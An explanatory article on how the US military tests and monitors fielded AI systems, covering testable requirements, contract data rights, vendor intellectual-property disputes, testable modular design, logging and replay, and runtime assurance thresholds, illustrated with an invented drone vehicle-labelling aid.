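# Reporting the limits of fielded military AI systems and designing them to be tested and monitored

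## What military testing is and why AI strains it

Armed forces test equipment to find out what it can do before lives depend on it. Testers run a system under chosen conditions, measure what happens and report to the officials who decide whether to buy it, change it or send it to units. A system is "fielded" once operational units have it. Test reports matter more than usual for AI systems, because many of them work well in some conditions and badly in others, and the operator often cannot tell from the output whether the system is working well.

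Most public documents on testing military AI come from the United States, where testing has two main parts. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it does its job in a mission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires evaluators of AI systems to determine operational effectiveness (whether units can accomplish the mission with the system) and suitability (whether they can keep it running and use it in the field), along with survivability and lethality where those apply. A system can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing, as a radio might if it met its specification but soldiers couldn't use it while wearing winter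 gloves.

### Who does the testing

A contractor usually builds the system and runs the earliest tests. The programme manager, the government official responsible for cost, schedule and performance, oversees the contract and so has much influence over what the contractor must hand over and how early others see it. Government test teams also carry out developmental testing. Each service's operational test agency runs operational testing and is independent of the programme manager, because a manager with a delivery date has reasons to want favourable results.

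Two senior Pentagon officials oversee military testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategies of certain large programmes and advises on others. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). A different official, the milestone decision authority, normally decides whether a programme can move to its next stage.

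The commander and the operator come at the end of this chain and usually have not seen any of the tests. The commander decides whether to use the system on a particular mission, and the operator decides, sometimes within seconds, whether to believe a particular output. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported to Congress in 2021, stated their problem in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

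Two of the American names are new, and earlier documents use the old ones. An executive order of September 2025 lets the Department of Defense call itself the Department of War, although Congress had not written the name into law by late October 2026, according to Defence24's *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump's plans falling apart?* (2026). In November 2026 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues guidance on testing AI, became the Super Intelligence Office. Acquisition and responsible-use rules did not change, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Outside experts have since urged the office to publish more, as its predecessor did, Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

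### An example system

An invented example of a military AI system is a tool that helps an analyst identify vehicles in drone video. A small drone circles at about 1,000 metres and sends pictures to a ground station. Software there draws a box around each vehicle and gives it one of six labels, such as tank or civilian lorry, and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the picture fits the label. An analyst watches the screen and decides what to report to the commander.

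The aid doesn't fire weapons, but its mistakes can spread to other systems. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes chains of AI systems in which a classifier's output goes into a tool that ranks targets, and the ranking may then go into another tool that matches targets with weapons.

The developer trained the aid mostly on pictures from desert ranges and tested it mostly over desert by day, where it gets about 95 per cent of labels right. The testers also had a few hours of video over woodland and towns, very little from dusk and none over snow. If a brigade equipped with the aid is ordered to a northern forest in November, the 95 per cent figure will be of little use to it, because that figure is accurate for desert by day.

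### Why a learned model resists testing

Suppose engineers had written the aid by hand as a set of rules, such as "if the vehicle has tracks, a turret and a long gun, label it a tank". A tester could read the rules and see exactly which conditions they use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls such programs procedural AI and sets them aside. For a tester, they are "just software" and present only the usual difficulties of software.

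The aid, by contrast, was developed from examples rather than from a written description of a tank. The developer showed a model a large number of correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Engineers call this supervised learning. The mathematics resembles ordinary statistical regression, but the parameters are harder to interpret, which matters for testing. In a regression of fuel use on load, an engineer can read from one coefficient how many litres an extra tonne adds. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no single one can be interpreted in terms of features such as turrets or shadows.

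The Department of Defense gives five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and all five apply to the aid. One is that outputs are unpredictable in practice. Someone has to run the aid on a new picture to learn what label it will give. Training also involves chance, and the manual requires the department's testers to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same data will produce different models.

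Small changes in the input can also change the output. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with ten tonnes and then with twelve can assume that it will bear eleven. Testers cannot make the same kind of assumption about the aid, which might label a lorry correctly at noon and at two o'clock but label it as artillery at one because a shadow fell across the cab.

Errors like that are hard to interpret because learned models are opaque. When hand-written code fails, an engineer can look for the faulty line and work out which other inputs will reach it. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a learned model's decision logic as essentially a black box. The aid may have learned to recognise tanks partly by the marks they leave in sand. That shortcut would raise its score in desert trials, and nobody might notice the problem until the aid was used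 on frozen ground.

The number of dimensions is a further obstacle. The department is referring to the model's parameters, which are far too many to inspect one at a time, but the conditions of use also form too many combinations to test. For example, the aid's performance could depend on terrain, season, hour, weather, height, camera angle, vehicle type and camouflage. If each of these eight conditions had only five values, there would be 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and a team that flew ten of them every day would need 107 years to finish.

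The remaining reason is that outputs depend on the training data in complex ways. If the developer adds 5,000 pictures of vehicles in snow, the new model will probably do better over snow but may do slightly worse over sand, and nobody can work out either change from the pictures alone. Testers therefore have to examine the dataset as well as the model. They also have to keep up with changes to both, because developers update these systems quickly and a test report may describe a version that units no longer use. Horvitz and colleagues point out that data needs version control just as code does, and that training a model takes enough time and computing power to hinder rapid releases.

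Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the impossibility of exhaustive testing does not by itself set AI apart. But testers of ordinary software can read the code and sort the inputs into groups that it treats alike, so one trial can stand for thousands. The Department of Defense concludes that the new factors undermine this step from particular tests to general judgements, and this seems to be the real difficulty. A thousand good results over desert support a prediction about the next desert flight, but it is unclear how much they support one about a flight over forest, and knowing the model's design does little to help the tester decide.

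The NSCAI commissioners acknowledged that people and conventional programs also have limits, but held that there is less science to explain why, when and how AI systems fail. They wrote that AI systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence, and that those edges are hard to locate in advance. Horvitz and colleagues conclude from this that developers mostly discover what an AI system can do by experiment, with little help from predictive analysis. AI systems are therefore the hardest to test, and developers have the fewest alternatives to testing them.

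War makes this problem worse because an opponent chooses some of the conditions. A sample of flights in varied weather gives a fair estimate of performance only if conditions don't change in response to the system's weaknesses. An enemy crew that discovers which netting makes the aid miss a tank will use that netting every day. Michèle Flournoy, a former Under Secretary of Defense, said at a 2020 event hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that adversaries will try to poison the data and make systems malfunction. She wanted the department to invest in red-teaming, in which friendly specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

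For these reasons, a single pass or fail result is a poor way to judge a learned system. Characterisation, which measures how the system's behaviour varies across conditions, is more useful to a commander. It produces an operating envelope, the set of conditions and tasks for which there is evidence that the system performs acceptably. The aid's envelope is currently little more than desert in daylight. The aid may work well over forest, but nobody has evidence either way, and the brigade needs to know that before it leaves.

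### How disclosure of limits became a demand

The idea that developers should disclose limits of this kind, and build systems so that testers can find them, developed in the United States over about five years, starting with ethical principles. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended principles for military AI in October 2019, and the Department of Defense adopted five in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Horvitz and colleagues interpret "reliable" as performing as intended within the intended domain of use. Someone then has to write that domain down, but the principles don't specify who or in how much detail.

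In October 2020, Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published *Building Trust Through Testing*, a report from the consultancy WestExec Advisors. According to CSET, they argued that a robust testing system would increase trust in AI and so speed up its deployment. This argument was useful for persuading officials in a hurry, who might otherwise see testing only as delay. The report named brittleness, the availability of data and the difficulty of integrating complex systems as obstacles. ITEA (2020), the professional association for testers, counted 11 recommendations in the report, including a coordinating body in the Secretary's office and a testing framework scaled to risk. Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, still asked at the CSET event whether high standards would promote innovation or stifle it.

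The NSCAI commissioners were more specific about what to disclose. They published a first version of their recommended practices in July 2020. In the fuller 2021 text, Horvitz and colleagues called for clear documentation of performance across diverse environments, of the assumptions and caveats behind each test, and of the need to retest when a system is used in a new setting. In its final report, NSCAI judged the testing used for older systems insufficient for AI and called for "an entirely new type" of testing. In a footnote, the commissioners also suggested that teams explore a label naming the narrow task for which a system was designed and tested. Vendors, too, were asking the government to make clear which monitoring instruments it wanted them to build in.

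In a 2023 report for the Air Force, the National Academies treated how much testing is enough as the fundamental question, and observed that users will judge an AI system against whatever they had before it. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon on technology, wanted to stop tying tests to the stages of a purchase and instead test continuously, including during training and operations.

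A Department of Defense manual made some of this a requirement in December 2024. It requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, the kind used in the labelling aid, and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The department's February 2025 guidebook offers advice to government test teams, much of it about the period before there is anything to test. It recommends that testers join a project at the start and help write requirements that a workable test programme could check.

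## Writing requirements and contracts that allow testing

The requirement and the contract largely determine what testers can learn about a system, and officials write both before the developer writes any code. The requirement sets out what the system has to do, and therefore what a test has to measure, while the contract sets out what the vendor has to hand over. If the contract for the vehicle-labelling aid doesn't mention training data, the vendor can later refuse to tell a tester how many of the training pictures showed snow, or charge for the answer. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers involved from the time officials first ask companies what they could offer, before a formal programme exists.

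### Making a requirement testable

Suppose the requirement for the aid is that it "identifies vehicles accurately in all weather". No test could show that the aid had met it. "Identifies" could mean noticing a vehicle, recognising it as military or naming its type. "Accurately" has no number attached, and "all weather" includes fog too thick for any camera. A testable version might read:

> When the drone circles at 800 to 1,200 metres over snow-covered coniferous forest, in daylight and with visibility of at least 5 kilometres, the aid shall find and correctly label at least 90 per cent of tanks with half or more of their outline in view. Tests shall show this with 95 per cent confidence, using vehicles and sites that the developer has not seen.

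This version specifies a task, the conditions, a measure, a threshold and a level of statistical confidence. It also covers much less than the original, so the buyer would need similar requirements for other vehicles and conditions. Another requirement should limit false alarms, for example by allowing the aid to label no more than 2 per cent of civilian lorries as tanks.

The measure here is recall, the share of real tanks that the aid finds. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, would be a poor substitute. If 95 of every 100 vehicles on a road are civilian lorries, software that labels every vehicle a civilian lorry is 95 per cent accurate even though it never finds a tank.

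The confidence level determines how many tanks the testers need. An aid that finds 90 per cent of tanks would find 29 out of 29 just under 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score on 29 tanks would meet the requirement. But even an aid that finds 95 per cent of tanks would get a perfect score less than a quarter of the time. If the testers use 200 tanks and allow up to 12 misses, the 95 per cent aid passes about four times in five, and the 90 per cent aid still passes only about 3 per cent of the time. Each tank must be a separate sighting, because a thousand pictures of one tank from a circling drone add little to the first. If a day's flying yields ten separate sightings, testing this one combination of terrain, season and light takes 20 days.

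Testers have traditionally checked that a requirement is testable in principle, and the Department of Defense now wants them to check also that the necessary testing is feasible and affordable. A buyer who can't pay for 20 days of testing in every condition could set thresholds for the few that matter most to the mission and ask only for measured performance in the rest. Separate thresholds are also safer than a single threshold for average performance, since improving a learned model's average can make its worst results worse, as the department warns.

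A buyer might avoid choosing a number by asking for an aid that "detects targets as well as humans", but the department gives this as an example of a requirement that is hard to establish. "Humans" could refer to the best analyst or the average one, at peak or typical performance, and analysts vary a great deal. The department also holds that AI is a design choice and shouldn't itself be a requirement. Its guidebook refers to a requirements system that the Pentagon replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, but the advice on wording applies equally well to the new system.

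Programme offices then break these top-level requirements into detailed ones for the developers. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) offer a checklist for this step, which they prepared at the research organisation MITRE for the Pentagon's developmental test office. Its questions include whether the requirements cover what the system does outside its safe operating bounds, how it logs its activity, when the model needs retraining and how to swap in a new one. The answers affect the test plan. If nobody has defined the hardware's limits, testers should push it until it fails. If there is no procedure for swapping the model, they should ask for a live demonstration. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for pilot projects to validate their recommendations, so there is little evidence yet that the checklist improves testing.

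### What to secure by contract

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing has the most specific list of what testers need. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to July 2026 and shows no amendment to the manual. Every row of this table except the last comes from the manual, and the uses are illustrations based on the aid.

| What the buyer secures | What testers can do with it |
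|---|---|
| Training and validation data, with metadata | Find missing terrain, seasons and vehicle types, and check that the data contains none of their test pictures |
| Model architecture and trained parameters | Run the exact model on government machines and search it for weaknesses |
| Training settings, such as hyperparameters | Repeat the training and see how much the result varies by chance |
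| Access to the developer's version records and computing environment | Confirm that the model under test is the one the vendor will deliver |
| Interface control documents | Feed recorded video into the aid and capture its output |
| Software emulations | Run tests without a drone or ground station |
| Safety, software, hardware and mission assurance documents | Examine the evidence behind the developer's claims |
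| Rights to log and audit | See what the aid did in trials and in service, and check it independently |

The manual makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that testers have access to training data, metadata and technical specifications, and that the developer's datasets, trained models and associated data rights are available. It also directs the test organisations to help shape the contract. But these are duties of government officials, and the vendor has to provide only what the contract requires.

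Logging is easy to leave out because the aid works without it. The Department of Defense warns that expanded diagnostic instruments will be available only if the contract provides for them, and that they add weight and use space and power. They are mainly useful for showing whether a system reached a good result for a good reason. The department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI, also lists access for model auditing and asks whether the buyer and vendor have budgeted for monitoring, retraining and updating the documentation.

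The government can hold a dataset without having the right to use it as it likes. Under the Department of Defense's *IP Guidebook* (2025), the government's standard rights depend on who paid for development. PilieroMazza's *DOD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook*, a law firm's summary, describes three basic funding scenarios. The government generally gets the widest rights when it paid for everything, the narrowest when the vendor did, and "government purpose rights" when they shared the cost. Rights can differ between parts of one product, so a vendor that built its detector with its own money and then collected forest pictures at the army's expense may owe the army much wider rights in the pictures than in the detector. In November 2025 the Department of War replaced its 1993 procedures for acquiring contractors' data and the rights to it.

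Commercial products are a large exception. Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the government often accepts the vendor's usual licence for them, which can restrict use to particular programmes, users or environments. Toh and Gledhill (2025) point out in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that Congress has stretched "commercial" to cover military technology "of a type" that the public customarily uses. The army's licences for Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse drone and satellite imagery, count as commercial. Toh and Gledhill want contracts to guarantee access to the data needed for meaningful testing.

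A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary may help with one item on the list. According to Courtney, it directs programme managers to enforce open interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect to the system without the main contractor's help. Testers could use the same documents to connect their equipment. However, open interfaces don't give testers the training data, and Courtney notes that the memorandum doesn't change the terms of older contracts.

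### When the developer and the tester are separate

A company that builds AI for its own use can let its testers look at everything, but a government test team works outside the company that holds the model. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that this separation makes many test methods from AI researchers inadequate for defence programmes.

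Seif and colleagues give the example of software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, much like the labelling aid. They include a map of where in the picture the software missed or misplaced objects, and most of the errors were near the edges. A government team with that map would know to fly some tests with vehicles at the edge of the picture. But developers' evidence of this kind is typically proprietary, so the team would have to find the problem itself and might miss it. Developers can lack useful information too, because the government may hold sensitive pictures that would improve the model but that it can't share. Among other steps, Seif and colleagues recommend that developers share summaries of their test data. An error map would be a good summary to share, since it helps testers a great deal and discloses little about how the model works.

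Civilian agencies have had similar trouble. According to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*, Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration had no documentation on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travellers' bodies.

### The dispute over intellectual property

Vendors have good reasons for withholding details of their models. A company may spend years on a model, and anyone with a copy of its parameters and the surrounding software can run it. *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes companies' fears that a customer could reverse-engineer their algorithms or a competitor could obtain them. Young Bang, a senior army acquisition official, conceded to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that some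 requests could give the army what it needs to reverse-engineer an algorithm.

Bang was discussing an "AI bill of materials", a document in which contractors would describe how they had trained a model and where it might be vulnerable. The army floated the idea in 2023 and dropped it after what Breaking Defense called an industry outcry. C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024) reports that the army announced the change at a briefing on 22 April 2024, saying it would instead ask for a summary card with a few statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. The army had wanted the bill of materials mainly for security reasons, including the risk of poisoned data, but it would also have helped testers. A brigade could learn from a summary card that the aid was meant for drone video, but probably not whether its training pictures included snow.

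Some of the friction comes from the government asking for too much. *IP Law Small Business Boot Camp* (2025), a set of training slides, lists industry complaints that the government seeks government purpose rights in everything, regardless of need. It also lists the government's own problems, including a lack of expertise in intellectual property. The Department of Defense suggests being more selective. Testers explain how much time or money each piece of information would save, and the buyer may invite bids with different levels of sharing. For example, one bidder for the aid might share its training data, so that 40 days of test flights are enough, while a cheaper bidder keeps its data secret, so that 100 days are needed. The buyer can then compare the full cost of each bid, including testing.

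The bill of materials is under discussion again, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports growing interest in it among government agencies, standards bodies and industry. Courtney proposes a standard version for the Pentagon that would list any pre-trained components with their licences and record the government's rights in each part. This version would require more than the army's summary card did, so vendors may well raise the same objections.

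### What testers can conclude at each level of access

Testing with full access, which Seif and colleagues call white-box testing, lets testers look for the causes of errors. If they suspect that the aid relies on tank tracks in sand, they can count how many training pictures of tanks show tracks, then retrain the model on pictures without them to see if the problem disappears. Even with full access, testers still need to try the aid on flights over forest.

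Grey-box testing relies on partial knowledge of a model. A vendor might supply the model's design and a count of training pictures by terrain and season, but withhold the pictures and parameters. Testers could then concentrate on conditions with few pictures, although they would have to trust the vendor's count. Lack of time can also leave testers with only partial knowledge. Seif and colleagues classed one of their own models as grey-box because its training pictures, though public, were too many to look through.

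Query-only access, a form of black-box testing, lets testers send in pictures and receive labels and scores. They can measure recall and false alarms in the conditions they sample, with the same statistical confidence as with full access. But they can't tell whether the aid was right for the right reasons, and the Department of Defense considers knowing this essential for extending results to other conditions. They also can't rule out that the vendor trained the aid on some of the same pictures. If the model runs on the vendor's server, the contract should also bar the vendor from keeping the test pictures or changing the model without notice. Limited access is a problem with commercial general-purpose models too, and DefenseScoop quotes a critic who wanted to know whether their vendors had given the Pentagon the parameters.

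Testing on the vendor's premises is a compromise that can give testers up to full access without a copy of the aid leaving the building. But the vendor controls the machines, and the government may be unable to bring classified pictures to the site. The contract also needs to provide for return visits, because the vendor will keep updating the aid after the first visit.

A trusted agent can help when the vendor and the government don't want to show each other their data. The Department of Defense's manual requires the programme manager, with the test organisations, to establish one to help develop and maintain the test datasets, including those withheld from the developer. The manual doesn't define "trusted agent" or give the agent a role in protecting vendors' secrets, but an agent bound to confidentiality by both sides could compare the vendor's training pictures with the government's withheld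 ones and report only overlaps and gaps. The testers would depend on the agent's competence, since they couldn't repeat the comparison themselves.

None of these arrangements helps if testers don't know a component exists. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that contracts require vendors to share information about design techniques and engineering practices. One purpose is to reveal which parts of a system use AI that is hard to assure or maintain, and so avoid "hidden AI". The drone's camera, for instance, might contain a learned program that sharpens each picture before the aid receives it. An update to that program could change the aid's results even if nobody had changed the aid itself. Wallin also advises the Pentagon to identify such systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test, rather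 than rely on vendors or programme offices to report them.

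## Designing the system so that it can be tested and observed

A design is testable if testers can put the system into a chosen state and then see what it did and how it got that result. Engineers call these two properties controllability and observability. If the vehicle-labelling aid were a sealed program, testers would have to wait for winter to find out how it behaves over snow, and if it missed a tank they would not learn why. With a testable design, they could feed it snow pictures in July and find the processing stage where the error occurred.

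Much of the official American advice on such designs is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers machines that act physically, such as drones and driverless vehicles. It doesn't cover decision aids like the labelling aid, but nearly all of its methods work for them too.

### Modular components and isolated code

A modular system consists of separate components that exchange data in a documented format. Suppose each picture from the drone passes through four components. A program in the camera sharpens the picture, a detector draws boxes around the vehicles, a classifier labels what is in each box, and a hand-written alert rule sends a message to brigade headquarters when it receives the label "tank". Testers can then give the classifier a set of boxes directly and measure its errors separately from the detector's.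 They can also replace one component without changing the others.

The US Air Force is building its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with piloted fighters, with separate flight and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy, which can come from a different company, handles tactics. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) reports that mission software from two companies has begun semi-autonomous flight tests on two different airframes, using one government-owned interface standard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, one of the aircraft completed a series of test points under Shield AI's program, then switched to Anduril's in mid-air and repeated them. The flight is better evidence that the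 interface works than that either program flies well, but it gave testers an unusually fair comparison, with the same aircraft, tasks and weather.

Open interfaces also let testers reuse their instruments, because a recorder that fits one system will fit the next. The Department of Defense lists as drawbacks the cost of staff to maintain the standards, some loss of efficiency, and the risk that an enemy will learn how the system works by studying an open standard. It also warns that modules can depend on one another in ways the interface does not show. For example, a new detector might draw slightly tighter boxes than the old one. The boxes would still be in the right format, but a classifier trained on looser boxes might start mistaking tanks for lorries. Testers therefore need to retest the whole aid whenever the detector changes, even if the new detector passed its own tests.

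Designers can help testers with little effort by marking the learned components on engineering diagrams. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King et al., 2024) does this for an army research vehicle with an AI route planner. Its diagrams show which data enter and leave the planner and which ranges of output are acceptable, so that testers know where to probe. Pomales and colleagues had not yet measured how much the diagrams help testers.

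Code isolation goes further than modularity and prevents a fault in one piece of software from spreading to another. Developers use it mainly to separate critical software, such as flight controls, from everything else. Testers can then examine changes to the critical code thoroughly and check other changes briefly. If the aid's map display can't interfere with the classifier's memory or processor, a new set of map symbols may need only an afternoon of testing and no flights. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, calls for "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission components so that units can receive software updates quickly.

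Isolation costs money at the start because developers need separate environments for the two kinds of code. Isolation is also limited in learned systems. All six of the classifier's labels come from one set of parameters, so testers have to recheck all six after any retraining.

### Controlling what the system receives

Input injection means feeding data into a system in place of what its sensors would supply. The point where the data enter determines what the test covers. Injecting snow pictures before the sharpening program tests the whole chain, whereas injecting labels directly into the alert rule tests only the rule.

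Injection also helps when testers lack the right equipment. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes teaching systems to "pretend". If a test range has no T-72 tank, software can change the classifier's label for a shipping container to "T-72" before passing it on. Everything after the classifier then behaves as if a T-72 were there, but the test doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a real one. The method also requires a system that produces a label partway through its processing, and a single large network that turns pictures directly into actions may not produce one.

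Porter and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might use the same access, and would leave each programme to weigh the risk. An intruder who could inject labels into the aid could remove tanks from the alerts. The developer could remove the injection port before delivery, but units would then receive a different version from the one that testers examined. Requiring a physical key to use the port would keep the versions the same and reduce the risk, but not eliminate it.

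Testers need their own interface for this work. The Department of Defense describes one that lets them build scenarios, alter sensor readings, introduce software faults, override the controls and stop the system in an emergency. The analyst should have none of these controls. The analyst's screen should look the same in a trial as on a mission, or the trial won't show how people use the aid. A tester interface is expensive to build and maintain, and injected events can be less realistic than real ones.

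A simulation interface connects the system to an artificial world that responds to what the system does. This matters a great deal for software that steers, because each turn changes the next image it receives, but little for the aid, which only watches. In software-in-the-loop tests, the program runs on ordinary computers. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, it runs on the real equipment while a simulator supplies the sensor data. Engineers used both kinds of test to connect Shield AI's program to Anduril's aircraft before the two-program flight, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026).

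Faults found in simulation don't always occur in reality. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used simulation to look for failures in small drones as they changed flight mode. The researchers then tried to recreate the failures outdoors with a six-rotor drone, except for three they had judged to be false positives. Most recurred, but at least one did not, probably because the simulated drone flew slightly differently from the physical one. Simulation is therefore a good way to find faults cheaply, but it is weaker evidence that faults are absent. For example, artificial snow may lack the features of real snow that confuse a classifier.

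### Recording, replay and version stamps

To diagnose a result, testers need at least the exact input and the output. They can't record these by hand. A note such as "tank at edge of wood, overcast" fits thousands of different pictures, and the aid may label some correctly and mislabel others. Porter and colleagues conclude that systems have to record their own data, and want this to be a formal requirement for virtually all AI systems. They also want programmes to have a secure pipeline for moving and storing the records from the start, because those that left this until late have ended in chaos.

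The amount of data to store depends on where the video is recorded. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour. If the drone sends compressed video at 8 megabits a second, the ground station can save that stream in 3.6 gigabytes an hour. It should save the stream as received, since compressing the video again would change the pictures slightly and might change the labels. Porter and colleagues suggest recording almost everything early on, when nobody knows which data matter, and reducing this after fielding to a core set, which could be expanded again after an accident. The records need protection because an enemy who read them could work out how the system behaves, and one who altered them could corrupt later training or testing.

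Exact replay means running the same input through the same system and getting the same result. Besides the video, the recorder must save the settings, the software's internal state when the recording began, any random numbers it used and the time each picture arrived. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can alter the last digits of a score, so developers may have to accept slower arithmetic during replay. Exact replay lets testers change one thing at a time. If the system missed a tank in flight but detects it when they replay the flight on a faster computer, the original machine was probably dropping pictures, and more training data wouldn't help.

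A version stamp identifies the model, software and settings that produced an output. It adds only a few bytes to each message, and it should be on every output because two ground stations in one brigade may run different versions. Suppose that in March headquarters receives a false report of a tank, and investigators look at it in May, after two updates. The stamp lets them load the right version and replay the video. Otherwise they might test the May version, find nothing wrong and close the case.

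### Tracing a fault through the logs

A system's inputs and outputs alone are often consistent with several explanations of its behavior. The Department of Defense recommends also recording the steps between them: what the system detected, what it inferred and which action it selected. This practice, which the department calls cognitive instrumentation, consists largely of logging data at points along the processing chain and building tools to display them.

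Suppose a tank stands half under the trees during a trial and headquarters receives no alert. The table shows two different logs that the system could have recorded in that case.

| Stage | Log with a perception error | Log with a decision error |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from the camera | Half of the tank in view | Half of the tank in view |
| Detector | One box, in the right place | One box, in the right place |
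| Classifier | "Civilian lorry", score 0.81 | "Tank", score 0.84 |
| Alert rule | No alert, because the label isn't "tank" | No alert, because the rule needs ten "tank" labels in a row and got seven |

In the perception error, the alert rule worked properly but was given a wrong label. Testers can confirm this by injecting the label "tank" and checking that the alert goes out. They then work backwards by replaying the picture without sharpening. If the classifier now gives the right label, the fault is in the camera's sharpening program, and retraining the classifier would change the wrong component. If the label is still wrong, testers might next look for a gap in the training pictures, such as a lack of tanks under trees.

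In the decision error, the classifier was right, but the rule was too strict for a vehicle that kept disappearing behind branches. A programmer could change "ten" to "five" in a minute, but the testers would then need to measure how many false alerts the looser rule produces.

Logs can also expose a lucky success, such as a correct "tank" label on a box that contains mostly tracks in the sand.

Cognitive instrumentation shows where an error entered the chain, but not always why. The classifier remains opaque, and nobody knows in advance which of its millions of internal values would be worth saving. Using a language model's written reasoning as a log brings other problems. The Department of Defense accepts that testers may still need separate tools for explaining AI models, and it found few resources to recommend on cognitive instrumentation. It also lists as drawbacks the cost of building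 the instruments and the risk that testers will have more data than they can examine.

The same equipment lets a system record decisions that it isn't yet allowed to carry out. Porter and colleagues compare this to the training of hospital doctors, who do simple tasks under supervision while their seniors ask what they would do in harder cases. An aircraft approved only for reconnaissance could log when it would have jammed a radar, and evaluators could check those choices before approving jamming. The aid could run a new classifier beside the old one on real missions without showing the new one's output. The weakness of this method is that the recorded decisions are never carried out, so evaluators can see that the aircraft would have jammed a radar but not how the enemy would have reacted.

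### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance limits the harm that a complex component can do while the system is operating. For instance, when a learned program steers a drone, a simpler monitor compares the drone's state and the program's commands with limits that engineers set in advance. When a switching rule is met, the system transfers control to a fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that climbs and holds position. The rule also has to specify when the learned program gets control back.

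Runtime assurance doesn't require AI. Some F-16s carry a system without machine learning that predicts collisions with the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The monitor doesn't depend on how a command was produced, so it can supervise a neural network or a human pilot in the same way. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) presents runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a design with several layers of protection. A filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, a separate monitor can hand control to a human safety pilot, and the pilot can take over at any time.

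#### Choosing the threshold

The switching rule is often a threshold that someone has to choose. Suppose the drone must stay above a minimum height, and the learned program might send it into a descent at 10 metres per second. The monitor and motors take 0.6 seconds to react, during which the drone drops 6 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 12.5 metres (10² ÷ 8). The monitor therefore has to switch while the drone is still at least 18.5 metres above the minimum.

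The altimeter also has an error, which differs from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and safe flights take place 30 metres above the minimum, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold above the minimum | Late switches per 1,000 dangerous descents | False switches per 1,000 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 metres | 500 | Fewer than 1 |
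| 24.5 metres | 23 | 33 |
| 27.5 metres | 1 | 202 |

A higher threshold catches more dangerous descents and interrupts more safe flights. The right threshold depends partly on how common dangerous descents are. If the program starts one on one flight in 1,000, over 10,000 flights the middle threshold produces about 333 false switches and 10 real ones. A crew that sees that 97 per cent of switches are false may turn the monitor off. Porter and colleagues make a similar calculation for a machine that flags 99 per cent of mined routes and clears 95 per cent of safe ones. If one route in a hundred is mined, only 17 per cent of its warnings are correct.

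Better sensors can ease the trade-off between late and false switches. With an altimeter error of 1 metre instead of 3, a threshold of 21.5 metres would give about one late switch per 1,000 dangerous descents and practically no false ones. A programme office in this position might do better to buy the more accurate altimeter than to debate the threshold.

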